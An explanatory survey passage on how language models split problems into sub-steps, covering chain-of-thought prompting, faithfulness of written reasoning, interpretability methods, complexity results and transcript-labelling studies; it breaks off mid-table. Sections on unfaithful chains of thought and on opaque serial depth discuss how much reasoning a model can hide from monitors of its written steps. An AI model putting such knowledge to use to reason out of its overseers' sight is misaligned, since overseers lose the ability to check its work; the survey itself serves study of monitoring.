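# Hierarchical decomposition in language-model reasoning: how step-splitting arises and whether it reflects internal structure

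## What it means for a language model to split a problem

Hierarchical decomposition means solving a problem by breaking it into smaller ones, solving those, and combining the results. Large language models do this visibly when they reason in writing. Given a word problem, a model usually works out a few intermediate quantities and builds its answer from them. It is harder to find out what the model computes internally as it writes. It may compute the same quantities and use them in the same way, reach the same answer by another route, or have determined the answer before it writes the first step. Researchers have studied this with mathematical proofs, annotated transcripts, training experiments and measurements inside the network, which do not all address the same claim.

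### Sub-problems and dependency graphs

A school has 4 boxes of 6 pens and 3 boxes of 10 pens, and it gives away a third of all its pens. How many remain? The usual solution goes through five results:

- A = 4 × 6 = 24, the pens in the small boxes
- B = 3 × 10 = 30, the pens in the large boxes
- C = A + B = 54, all the pens
- D = C ÷ 3 = 18, the pens given away
- E = C − D = 36, the pens that remain

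A sub-problem is a part of a problem whose answer a later part needs. A, B, C and D are sub-problems, and E answers the question. In a dependency graph, each result is a node, with an arrow to every result that uses it. Here arrows run from A and B to C, from C to D and E, and from D to E.

No arrow joins A and B, so a solver may write either one first. C has two outgoing arrows because the solver needs 54 both to find the third and to subtract the third from it. The longest path from A to E runs through C and D and has three steps. Working in parallel cannot shorten this path, because each result on it depends on the one before.

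Simpler problems have simpler shapes. In a chain, each result feeds only the next one. In a tree, several results can flow into one, but none feeds more than one later result; A, B and C on their own form a tree. The full pens solution reuses C, which makes it a graph of a more general kind, and whoever solves it must keep 54 available after finding 18. (The word "tree" has another use in this literature. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, apply it to a search in which a model can leave one attempted solution for another.)

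A written solution presents its steps in sequence, so a reader has to work out which steps depend on which. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, represent these dependencies as a graph, with an arrow between two steps only where answering the later one requires the answer to the earlier one. If step A matters to step E only through step C, an arrow straight from A to E counts as an error. They asked nine models to produce such graphs for questions that chain several facts, and found that connecting the parts and answering them are separate skills. Given the sub-questions, Qwen3-32B scored 0.970 out of 1 on the arrows and 0.419 on the sub-answers, while Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.909 and 0.625. The researchers treat the graph as output and do not claim that it shows the model's hidden reasoning.

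Annotation adds some guesswork. *DAG-Math* (2025), which formalizes these graphs for mathematics, allows for arrows that the text leaves unstated, as when a model writes a conclusion without the reasoning behind it. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) obtains its graphs for GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, by prompting another model, GPT-5 mini, to extract the necessary statements and their dependencies from each question and its worked answer. Each graph represents one solution, but a problem can have several. Since two thirds of the pens remain, a solver can compute 54 × 2/3 = 36 without using D, or take two thirds of each kind and add 16 and 20. A network whose internal computation doesn't match an annotator's graph may therefore have solved the problem another way.

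### How a model produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe how they work for non-technical readers in *PatchLens*. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four for "Colosseum"), and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then refines these lists. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, never from later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each position separately. The numbers at a given layer and position are called the activations there. After the last layer, the model converts them into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to pick the next token. One run from input to next token is called a forward pass.

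Each component adds its output to the activations it receives, without overwriting them. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of methods for studying networks from within, layer ℓ computes

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h_(ℓ−1) is the output of the layer below and h′_ℓ is the state after the attention step. A sub-result from an early layer can therefore stay available to later ones. A network following the pens graph could compute 24 and 30 side by side, have 54 in place by some middle layer, and use it twice further up. The stack has a fixed number of layers, though, and the operations that wait for one another must all fit into it.

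A model can also store a sub-result in the text it writes. After choosing each token, the model appends it to the input and runs again, so once the model has written "54", that number is available to every later forward pass. Reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer is called a chain of thought, or CoT. When later passes use the written 54, the chain of thought is part of the computation as well as a possible description of it.

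### From steps on request to steps unasked

In 2022, people had to prompt language models to write out reasoning steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, placed eight worked examples with written-out reasoning before a new question, and large models then wrote out their own reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports the resulting gain on GSM8K as 16% to 47%. It lists Scratchpad, a 2021 method that also had models write intermediate steps, among the forerunners. The benefit appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Researchers soon found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could produce the same behaviour without examples, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023).

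In one control, Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots in place of reasoning, and accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. The same happened in another control, where the reasoning came after the answer. Extra tokens alone therefore did not produce the gain from reasoning, at least for the models of that time. The researchers also read 50 chains of thought that had led one model to a correct answer, and judged 48 of them mathematically sound. That result applies only to the text, and they called a full account of the computations behind an answer "an open question".

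*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that explicitly prompts a model to split a problem. The model first lists simpler sub-problems, then solves them in order, with the earlier answers included in the prompt for each new one. For easy word problems, a single prompt can cover both stages. In the paper's example, Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more than Elsa. The least-to-most solution first lists two questions, how many apples Anna has and how many the two have together, and then answers 7 and 12. The chain-of-thought solution used for comparison makes the same two calculations without first listing the questions.

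Least-to-most prompting helped most on problems longer than the examples. One task was to join the last letters of the words in a list. The least-to-most example took the answer for a shorter list and added one letter to it, while the chain-of-thought example worked through the longer list from the beginning. On lists of 12 words, a version of GPT-3 reached 74.0% accuracy with least-to-most prompting and 31.8% with chain of thought. Giving the chain-of-thought prompt eight examples raised its accuracy only to 38.4%, so the extra text in the least-to-most prompt might explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. On SCAN, a test of translating commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, the same model scored 99.7% with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with chain of thought when the sequences were longer than those in the benchmark's training set.

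Yang and colleagues call least-to-most prompting explicit decomposition, because the model names the sub-problems before it solves them. They call ordinary chain of thought implicit decomposition, because the split shows only in the steps, although both kinds appear in the text. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two words differently. It calls reasoning explicit when the model writes it out and implicit when it happens entirely in the activations. A plain chain-of-thought solution to the pens problem is therefore implicit decomposition in the first survey and explicit reasoning in the second. "Written decomposition" and "internal decomposition" are clearer terms. Written decomposition is a split into sub-problems that a reader can see in the chain of thought, and internal decomposition is a split in the model's own computation, where the network computes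 sub-results and then uses them.

Today's reasoning models write long chains of thought without being shown or told to. They are language models with further training, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. Their way of splitting problems comes from training and needs explaining, unlike the split in least-to-most prompting, which Zhou and colleagues put in the prompt.

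### Three claims about one solution

Suppose a reasoning model answers the pens problem with a tidy five-line solution. An observer might conclude any of the following:

- The text is split. The chain of thought contains sub-problems, with answers that later lines use.
- The computation is split. The network computes sub-results and uses them to reach 36.
- The text describes the computation. The sub-results on the page are the ones that produced the answer, and they depended on each other in the way the text presents.

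None of these guarantees the others. A model trained on this puzzle may recall 36 and then write out five steps that end there. The text is split, but the model got the answer in a single act of recall. (Writing "24" along the way also takes some computation, but the answer did not depend on it.) A model that must reply with one number may compute 54 and 18 in its middle layers and output 36, so the computation is split but no text describes it. Or the model may write only that it remembers the puzzle and that the answer is 36. If that is true, the text accurately describes the computation, and neither is split.

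It is harder to catch a mismatch when the written solution and the network both split the problem, but in different ways. The written solution goes through 54 and 18, while the network takes two thirds of each kind of pen and adds 16 to 20. Every written line is correct, and so is the answer, but the network used different steps to reach it.

The usual word for the match between text and computation is faithfulness, and experiments have shown that written steps can lack it. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, offer a way to measure part of it. For each written step they identify a minimal set of earlier steps that suffices to derive it. Then they estimate how far the model's prediction of the step depends on anything earlier outside that set. For E the set is C and D, and the excess is the conditional mutual information

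I(E; A, B | question, C, D),

which is the information that A and B still give about what the model will write for E once C and D are known. Any amount above zero is dependence that the written argument does not account for. Adding up the excess over all steps and dividing by the total dependence on earlier steps gives an unfaithfulness score for the whole chain.

In their experiments on mathematics and on questions that chain several facts, this kind of unfaithfulness at the answer was associated with greater uncertainty in the model's prediction. Its relation to correctness was weak or inconsistent, so a right answer is poor evidence of a faithful chain. The measure would miss a model that recalled 36 outright in the pens example, because the answer would not depend on the written steps at all and so would show no excess dependence. The measure also uses probabilities of text, so it cannot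 show whether a forward pass used 54 or used 16 and 20 as intermediate values.

### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers can tell whether a model's text is split into steps by reading the transcript, but to tell whether its computation is split, they have to look inside the network. Lincroft and colleagues divide the techniques for doing this into those that read activations (probes and lenses) and those that alter them to see how the output changes (ablation, activation patching and steering vectors).

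A probe is a simple classifier or linear map trained to read a property from activations. For the pens, a researcher would collect activations from thousands of similar problems, label each with its value of C, and fit a map from the activations to C. If the map gives the right C on new problems, the activations contain information about C in a form that this map can extract.

A probe can read a total from a network's activations even if the network never computed it. If the activations hold 24 and 30 separately, a linear probe can learn to add them and output 54. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) records the common view that linear probes are safer because a more complex probe may infer features that the network does not use, but for sums a linear probe runs the same risk. The choice of problems can also make probe results misleading. If every problem involves giving away exactly a third of the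 total, the amount given away and the amount left are fixed fractions of that total, so a probe that can read one of the three can read them all.

A network may encode a quantity merely because its input contained it, without using it to produce the answer. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this on sentence-reading networks that were not transformers. They trained the networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences with a past-tense main verb, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.9% for the same type of network trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors, since starting from random vectors in a related test cut the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to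 61.4%.

A lens translates a middle layer's activations into the words they would make most likely as output. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's final conversion step early. A researcher might see "54" ranked first in a middle layer and "36" ranked first near the top. Barez and colleagues explain that middle layers may store information in a format that the final step cannot read properly, and that a word that appears may have no role in the computation.

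Ablation removes part of the activations, such as by setting them to zero or to their average, to see what fails. If removing the part that seems to hold C makes the answer wrong but leaves other abilities intact, the answer depended on something stored there. If the answer stays correct, the result is inconclusive, because the network may hold a second copy of C or compute 36 another way.

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) also lists it under names such as causal tracing and interchange intervention. A second pens problem might have 5 small boxes, so that C is 60, D is 20 and the answer is 40. If the network follows the graph, copying the activations for C into the original run before the network computes D should change its answer from 36 to 40. Copying only the activations for D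 should give 54 − 20 = 34, which is the answer to neither problem. A network that multiplies C by two thirds has no D to replace, so it would not be expected to produce 34. If the output does follow the copied value in this way, that is much stronger evidence that the network uses the value than a probe can supply.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. They often compute it by taking the average activations over examples that show the behaviour and subtracting the average over examples that do not. If adding the vector makes a model list sub-problems more often, the direction influences that behaviour. However, the vector may shift several things at once or act through an unintended path, as Barez and colleagues warn, so the effect does not show how the network solves the sub-problems it lists.

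## Mathematical results on why steps help and when training finds them

Probes and patching test what one trained network does, while mathematical proofs address what transformers of a given design could compute and what training could teach them. The proofs give several separate reasons why writing out sub-problems helps, only one of which involves the number of layers.

### Why a fixed stack of layers is a limit

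Suppose someone shuffles five cups and calls out each swap. An observer can follow the swaps one at a time, but a transformer that has to answer immediately reads the whole list in parallel. It could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs in one round, the pairs into groups of four in the next, and so on, so that 1,000 swaps take about ten rounds. The number of rounds grows with the length of the list, but the transformer's number of layers is fixed. Complexity theorists widely believe that no method of reasonable size can track the cups in a fixed number of rounds.

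*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the limit in terms of Boolean circuits, which are dependency graphs of logical operations such as AND and OR. Without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve if majority votes also count as single operations. With T written steps, some transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of T operations can solve. In effect, the model writes the result of one operation per token and looks up earlier results when it needs them.

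Li and colleagues trained small transformers and got results consistent with this picture. The networks learned to add numbers modulo a fixed value, which is easy to do in parallel, without written steps. On three tasks that theorists believe to be serial, including one much like the cups example, networks without written steps had to be very deep or failed altogether. With written steps, shallow networks solved all three.

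The number of steps matters too. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that for an input of n tokens, about log n steps add little, and they found no concrete problem where so few would help. With a number of steps proportional to n, transformers can simulate any finite-state machine, including the cups example. With a number of steps polynomial in n, they can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The positive results assume an idealized form of attention and a slightly altered normalization step. The claim that steps add power also depends on conjectures that certain complexity classes differ.

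*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) avoids those conjectures. It proves that a transformer with L layers cannot apply L functions in sequence if

H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where H is the number of attention heads, d the dimension of their vectors, p the numerical precision in bits and n the input length. But this is a statement about enormous inputs. With two layers the exponent is 1/256, so even if H·d·p were only 2, the theorem would need a prompt of 2²⁵⁶ tokens. No existing model comes near the range where it applies.

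Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether the limit matters at ordinary lengths. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that written steps helped only on benchmarks it classes as P-complete, meaning among the hardest problems in P to solve in parallel, and not on those it places in TC⁰. The pattern is suggestive, but the labels strictly apply to idealized versions of the tasks, because complexity classes describe problems of unlimited size and a benchmark is a finite set of short questions.

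Following a chain of lookups can also take fewer layers than written steps. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must write at least k tokens to follow a chain of k lookups, unless it is very large relative to the input. A deeper network can combine lookups in pairs, as with the swaps, and finish in about log₂ k rounds. So a network could solve a chained problem correctly using intermediate results that appear in no step-by-step solution.

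### Opaque serial depth

To help with monitoring, researchers want to measure how much dependent computation a real model can do without writing anything down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can perform without passing through an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written token. They rewrite the network as a circuit of elementary operations and count the operations on the longest path. For example, adding n numbers two at a time gives a longest path of about log₂ n operations. Counting layers would be simpler, but it is not obvious what counts as a layer or whether an attention layer should count for more than a plain one.

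Formally, the depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody can find that circuit in practice, so the researchers construct one that computes the function and report its depth as an upper bound. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the bounds run from 4,490 for the smallest version to 11,662 for the largest, at maximum input length. Input length adds little to the bound, which for the smallest model is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T for T tokens. Designs that feed activations instead of words back into the network would raise the depth much more, because it would grow with the number of unwritten reasoning steps.

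The definition leaves open what counts as interpretable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a more specific criterion. Under their rule, a token interrupts the count only if three conditions hold:

- Pretraining on human-understandable material gave the model its initial use of these tokens.
- Developers have not enlarged the set of possible outputs beyond that material, for instance with invented symbols or raw activations.
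- Developers have not altered the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data.

Training is also not allowed to send gradients, the signals that adjust a network's weights, back through the token. Ordinary reinforcement learning is allowed, even if it makes the text hard to read. Allowing it is deliberate because it lets a developer work out the depth before training starts, but a low score therefore doesn't guarantee a legible chain of thought.

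Sheffield and colleagues also changed the unit of counting. One operation may now be any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit may have at most 10²⁶ operations. For a standard transformer with L layers, activations of dimension d and input length S, the depth is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

In a detailed count, Sheffield and colleagues find 1,954 levels in the smallest Gemma 3 model, less than half the earlier bound for the same network. For looped transformers, which run some layers repeatedly, the count grows in proportion to the number of repetitions. The measure can also be misleading. For example, 12,200 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's levels come from a repeated normalization that handles 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

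Most of the levels counted in these figures come from summing over the many inputs of each matrix multiplication, so a depth of 1,954 does not mean that the model can make 1,954 successive inferences. A short calculation like the pens problem may still fit easily into one pass, in which case the written steps may help for some other reason.

### Sub-problem labels can make a task learnable

One reason steps help is that a network may have enough layers for a task and still fail to learn it. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, studied a task called bit-subset parity. The input is a string of d bits, but only half of the positions matter, and the network is not told which ones. It must output whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even.

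With eight bits, the relevant positions might be 2, 3, 5 and 8. If they hold 1, 1, 0 and 1, the answer is "odd". A learner that had found only three of the four positions would still do no better than chance on random strings, because the missing bit flips the answer half the time. Training therefore has no improvement to build on until the learner finds all four.

With intermediate labels, the learner also sees the parity of the first pair (even) and of the second pair (odd), and then the parity of those two results. Each label depends on only two earlier values, so the network can learn each one separately. For longer strings, the labels form a binary tree. Wies and colleagues proved that with these labels, a simple network reaches any desired accuracy in a number of training updates polynomial in d. Without the labels, the error stays near chance unless the number of updates is exponential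 in d.

They tested the same task on a transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model from 2018. The transformer easily learned the task on 32-bit strings when given intermediate labels, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million updates.

The proof has narrower conditions than the experiment. It assumes a wide recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one item at a time, and lets training adjust only some of the weights. The negative half applies to full gradient descent, which uses all the data for every update. Under stochastic gradient descent, a specially constructed starting point can make parity learnable. Wies and colleagues extended the positive half to every problem in P, provided that training includes a label for each operation in a circuit that solves the problem.

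Lack of depth cannot explain the failure, because parity is easy to compute in parallel. Li and colleagues found that a single layer was enough to compute the parity of all the input bits. The labels help by guiding training toward a solution. Because someone has to supply them, the theorem explains why worked solutions are good training data but leaves open how a model might come up with its own way to split a problem.

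### Steps connect facts that training kept apart

Steps may help largely because of how ordinary text is structured. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) argues that reasoning in steps helps when training data link only closely related topics. An encyclopedia article on France names the capital, and the article on Paris describes its climate, but few passages link France directly to the climate of its capital. A model that first writes "Paris" can use two associations it has seen often.

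Take three yes-or-no variables, A, B and C, where A affects C only through B. The training data contain A with B and B with C, but never A with C. Suppose B is "yes" with probability 0.9 when A is "yes", and C is "yes" with probability 0.8 when B is "yes" and 0.2 when B is "no". Going through B gives

P(C | A) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

A model that has to estimate C directly from A has no examples to learn from. In the theorem it falls back on 0.5.

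The theorem covers chains of any length in which the training data contain only neighbouring pairs. It assumes an ideal learner that minimizes prediction error plus a penalty for predictions that differ from uniform. The penalty pulls even the neighbouring estimates slightly toward uniform, but chaining them still gives less bias than the direct estimate. The theorem also assumes that the learner is given the right intermediate variables, and it does not account for the limits of real networks and training.

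Prystawski and colleagues then trained transformers from scratch on artificial worlds of 100 linked variables. Each training text listed the values of some of the variables, and certain pairs never appeared together. When each text covered variables close to each other in the network of links, letting the model generate other variables first made its estimates for those pairs much more accurate. When the texts showed nearly all the variables, these intermediate steps did not help substantially. The steps were also unnecessary for pairs that had appeared together in the neighbourhood texts, because the model's direct estimates were already almost perfect.

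The model chose its own intermediate variables, and in 70% of cases they captured the whole influence of the known variable on the target. When the training texts were grouped by the wrong neighbourhoods, this fell to 34%. The model could have done this without planning, because every training text announced a target and then listed variables until it reached that target, so imitating the format would produce nearby variables anyway. The experiment also somewhat favours steps, because the researchers selected worlds and test pairs with strong dependencies. Within those limits, the experiment shows that a model can learn to write useful sub-problems from text prediction, without any reward for solving problems.

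### One large choice as a series of smaller ones

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat answering a question as classification, in which the model picks one of m possible answers. More answers make the task harder in two ways. The training examples for each answer become sparser, and the regions of input space that belong to different answers crowd together, so the network has to switch between answers over shorter distances. Combining the two effects gives an error that scales as

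m^(2/d) × D^(−1/d),

where D is the number of training examples and d is the intrinsic dimension of the input, roughly the number of independent ways in which inputs vary.

A chain of thought replaces one choice among N answers with a series of smaller choices, like a path down a tree. If the steps offer m₁, m₂, … options, these numbers multiply to N, but the errors only add up. The total is at most proportional to the sum of the terms m_k^(2/d). For N = 4,096 and d = 4, each term is the square root of the number of options:

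| Steps | Options per step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 12 | 2 | 17 |

The error is lowest when every step has the same number of options and that number is close to e^(d/2), here about 7.4. The best number of steps is (2/d) ln N, here about 4.2. Splitting further increases the error, because each additional choice is another chance to go wrong and the choices are already easy. On a small problem, splitting may not help at all. With 16 possible answers and the same d, one choice scores 4, two steps of four options also score 4, and four steps of two options score 5.7.

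The same reasoning applies to longer chains that reach the same answers by redundant routes. According to the theory, extra length helps up to a point if the original steps had more than e^(d/2) options, and hurts if they had fewer. Small transformers trained on artificial trees behaved this way. Nadgir and colleagues also varied the prompts to change how long two existing models reasoned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the fewest errors at intermediate lengths on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar pattern on competition problems, except that the hardest group had no clear best length. The researchers say that these results do not definitively prove that a best length exists.

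The theory's weak point is its sensitivity to d. The threshold e^(d/2) is about 7 for d = 4 and about 1,800 for d = 15, so a modest error in estimating d can change the prediction greatly. The derivation also compares upper bounds on error as if they were the actual errors, and assumes that d and D are the same at every step. It assumes that the model can already identify plausible next steps and only has to choose among them, so it does not explain how a model learns the tree.

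### How reward for the answer alone can produce steps

Reasoning models usually get much of their training from rewards for correct final answers. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved that such a reward is enough to produce step-by-step reasoning in one simple setting. The input is a shuffled list of links that form two separate chains of n points each, plus a starting point on one of them. The model writes points until it reaches the end of either chain, and it earns a reward if that chain contains the starting point.

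If TC⁰ differs from a larger class called NC¹, as theorists widely believe, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this task in a single step for chains of every length. With written steps, one layer is enough. The obvious method is to follow the links forward. A model could also move back and forth along the correct chain for a long time and still receive almost the full reward at the end, so the reward does not directly favour the short route.

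Training nonetheless finds the short route, provided that enough examples start near the end of a chain. Before training, the model sometimes jumps to the other chain or to a distant point on its own. After such a jump, by symmetry, it is equally likely to finish at either end. If h is the probability of at least one jump and S̄ the chance of success without one, the overall chance of success is

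S = (1 − h) × S̄ + ½ × h.

Suppose each step has a 20% chance of a jump. A model that needs two forward steps avoids jumping 64% of the time, so moving in the right direction makes a clear difference to its reward. If it needs 30 forward steps, it avoids jumping only about 0.1% of the time. Its success rate is then close to one half whatever it does, and the reward gives almost no information about which steps were good.

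The theorems show that with a fixed share of easy examples, training brings the probability of a forward step as close to 1 as desired, in time that grows with n². The model can then handle starting points farther from the end than any in its training data. If every example starts at least some fixed fraction of n away from the end, the model's behaviour stays practically unchanged for a training time exponential in n.

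The proof assumes a one-layer network with linear attention, where training follows exact average gradients and adjusts only the attention weights. It also assumes that the other weights already encode which two points each link joins. The model can write only points, cannot repeat the last one, and starts out somewhat more likely to step forward than backward. In further experiments, Ran-Milo and colleagues dropped most of these simplifications and got the same behaviour. However, the theorem describes how training strengthens a useful step that the model already takes occasionally, not where that step came from. Local structure in text or worked solutions could be part of the explanation.

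As a check on real language models, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations in which variables depend on one another. The reward depended on the final answer and its format. All the models faced the same test problems, at difficulty level 15:

| Training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model did much better on hard problems after training on a mixture without any hard problems than after training only on hard problems. Experiments with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave the same qualitative result, and a control indicated that greater variety in the training data did not fully explain the improvement. Training on only very easy problems also failed.

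The researchers also looked at how the trained Qwen model solved problems whose variables form a single chain. Another language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as tracing the chain back from the target and then calculating forward. However, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct could already write out reasoning before this training, so a rate measured afterwards does not by itself show that the reward produced the procedure. The result also describes only the written solutions, not the model's internal computation.

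### From a possible split to an actual one

Li and colleagues, like Merrill and Sabharwal, prove that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them, as parity illustrates. Wies and colleagues and Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training does find a solution, but for networks much simpler than a modern language model. Good performance cannot establish which procedure a modern model has learned, because different procedures can earn the same score, as the wandering solution to the chain task shows.

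Text and computation are hardest to separate in the simplest of these networks, the one-layer model of the chain task. Each new point depends only on the list of links and the last point written, so every intermediate result the model uses is in the text. A model with dozens of layers could solve the pens problem by a different route from the one it writes down. No theorem above rules that out, since the limits on depth apply to problems that grow without bound and the pens problem has five small steps.

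## Studies of the reasoning that models write

A reader can easily see that the five-line pens solution is split into sub-problems, but reasoning models often write hundreds of sentences per problem, including plans, doubts, repeated calculations and abandoned attempts. To compare many of these texts, researchers cut them into sentences or steps, label each piece from a fixed list, then count the labels or join the pieces into a graph. Another language model usually does most of the labelling.

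### Six states and the moves between them

Shahariar, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Hierarchical Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, sort each sentence or paragraph into one of six states:

- Initialization: restating the question or setting up the problem
- Deduction: calculating, or drawing a conclusion from what is known
- Augmentation: recalling a fact, testing an example, trying another path, planning or double-checking
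- Uncertainty: expressing doubt
- Backtracking: rereading the question or returning to an earlier step
- Conclusion: giving the final answer

The scheme has no separate state for splitting a problem into sub-problems, and classes it as augmentation, together with recalling facts and checking sums. It also merges neighbouring pieces that have the same label, so the five-line pens solution would become a single deduction state that doesn't show its four sub-problems.

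What the scheme does record is how a text moves from one kind of sentence to another. It treats the text as a path through a finite-state machine without memory, in which the next state depends only on the current one:

P(j | i) = (moves from state i to state j) ÷ (all moves out of state i).

For example, a solution might move from initialization to deduction, uncertainty, augmentation, deduction again, and then conclusion. Deduction is followed once by uncertainty and once by conclusion, so each of those transitions gets a probability of 0.5. The researchers pool the transition counts over all of a model's solutions to a set of problems.

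They tested three open reasoning models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort, on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and on the first 50 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels, and two people reviewed a tenth of them. The agreement was 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The path lengths below are average numbers of states, with sentences as the unit:

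| Model | AIME accuracy | AIME path length | GPQA accuracy | GPQA path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 43.3% | 30 | 60% | 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 67% | 216 | 70% | 73 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 73.3% | 172 | 72% | 98 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 83.3% | 226 | 68% | 123 |

Shahariar and colleagues conclude that longer paths go with higher accuracy in mathematics, and less reliably in science. Four rows of results are weak evidence for either claim. On AIME, gpt-oss-20b at medium effort wrote longer paths than Phi-4-reasoning but scored lower, and on GPQA the scores of Phi-4-reasoning and Qwen3-4B-Thinking differ by two questions.

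The paper also describes the weakest setting as poor in deduction, with a frequency of about 12% on AIME against 67% to 91% for the others. These figures can't be shares of the text, because the stronger models' figures for deduction, augmentation and uncertainty add up to well over 100%. By the paper's formula, they are average counts per solution. Deduction therefore makes up about 40% of the states in the weakest setting (12 of 30) and roughly the same share in the others (67 to 91 of 172 to 226). The low-effort solutions seem to have been shorter, with much the same proportion of deduction.

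Overall, models rarely moved straight from uncertainty to the conclusion, and doing so often came with lower accuracy. On the science questions, with paragraphs as the unit of analysis, gpt-oss-20b at low effort had the lowest score and went straight to the conclusion in 22.7% of its exits from uncertainty. Phi-4-reasoning had the highest score and went back to deduction or augmentation about 85% of the time, and it backtracked in most of the remaining cases.

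Other transition rates follow from solution length alone. A solution concludes only once, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking's solutions to the science questions had about 41 deduction states each, so the model could go from deduction to the conclusion at most 2.4% of the time. The actual rate was 1.6%, though the researchers infer from it that the model rarely commits to an answer.

### The same states in the activations

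Differences between models may have many causes, so a comparison of right and wrong solutions is more informative. Shahariar, Shayegani and colleagues made one for the version of the paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. According to Papernotes' summary of *Modeling Hierarchical Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, they estimate one table of transition probabilities from correct solutions and another from incorrect ones, and subtract:

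R(i, j) = P_correct(j | i) − P_incorrect(j | i).

A positive R marks a move that is more common in correct solutions. A move can also matter for what it makes possible later, so the method gives each one a long-term score,

Q(i, j) = R(i, j) + 0.9 × (the highest Q of any move out of j).

If the model finishes a sentence and is about to make a move that scores well below the best available one, the method adds a steering vector for the better move. Shahariar and colleagues report accuracy gains across four benchmarks, often with 25 times fewer interventions than simpler steering policies. Papernotes reports that on AIME, gpt-oss-20b at low effort rose from 43.3% to 56.7%, or four more problems out of 30, and the Qwen model solved one more. Always steering toward the move with the highest immediate R lowered the Qwen model's accuracy from 83.3% to 76.7%.

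To choose when to intervene, the method uses small classifiers that read the current state from the activations and predict the next one. Papernotes puts their accuracy above 90%. The network's activations therefore contain information about the kind of sentence it has just written and the kind that is coming. This is weaker than evidence of internal decomposition, because a classifier that recognizes deduction would give the same output whether the network had computed 54 or had computed 16 and 20. The steering results don't cover these sub-results either. The 2025 version of the paper explicitly makes no claim about internal mechanisms.

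The states also came from labelled text, so the classifiers could only find categories the researchers had already chosen. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) starts from the activations instead and looks for distinct regimes in how they change over time.

### ReasoningFlow: a graph of the text

A path of states leaves out which earlier result a step uses. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, record this by turning a text into a graph. Each node is a sentence, or part of one where two clauses do different jobs. There are eight types of node: planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example, reflection and conclusion. Arrows run only from earlier nodes to later ones and carry one of 14 labels:

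| What the arrow records | Labels |
|---|---|
| Where a step's content comes from | infer, execute, restate, elaborate-fact, exemplify |
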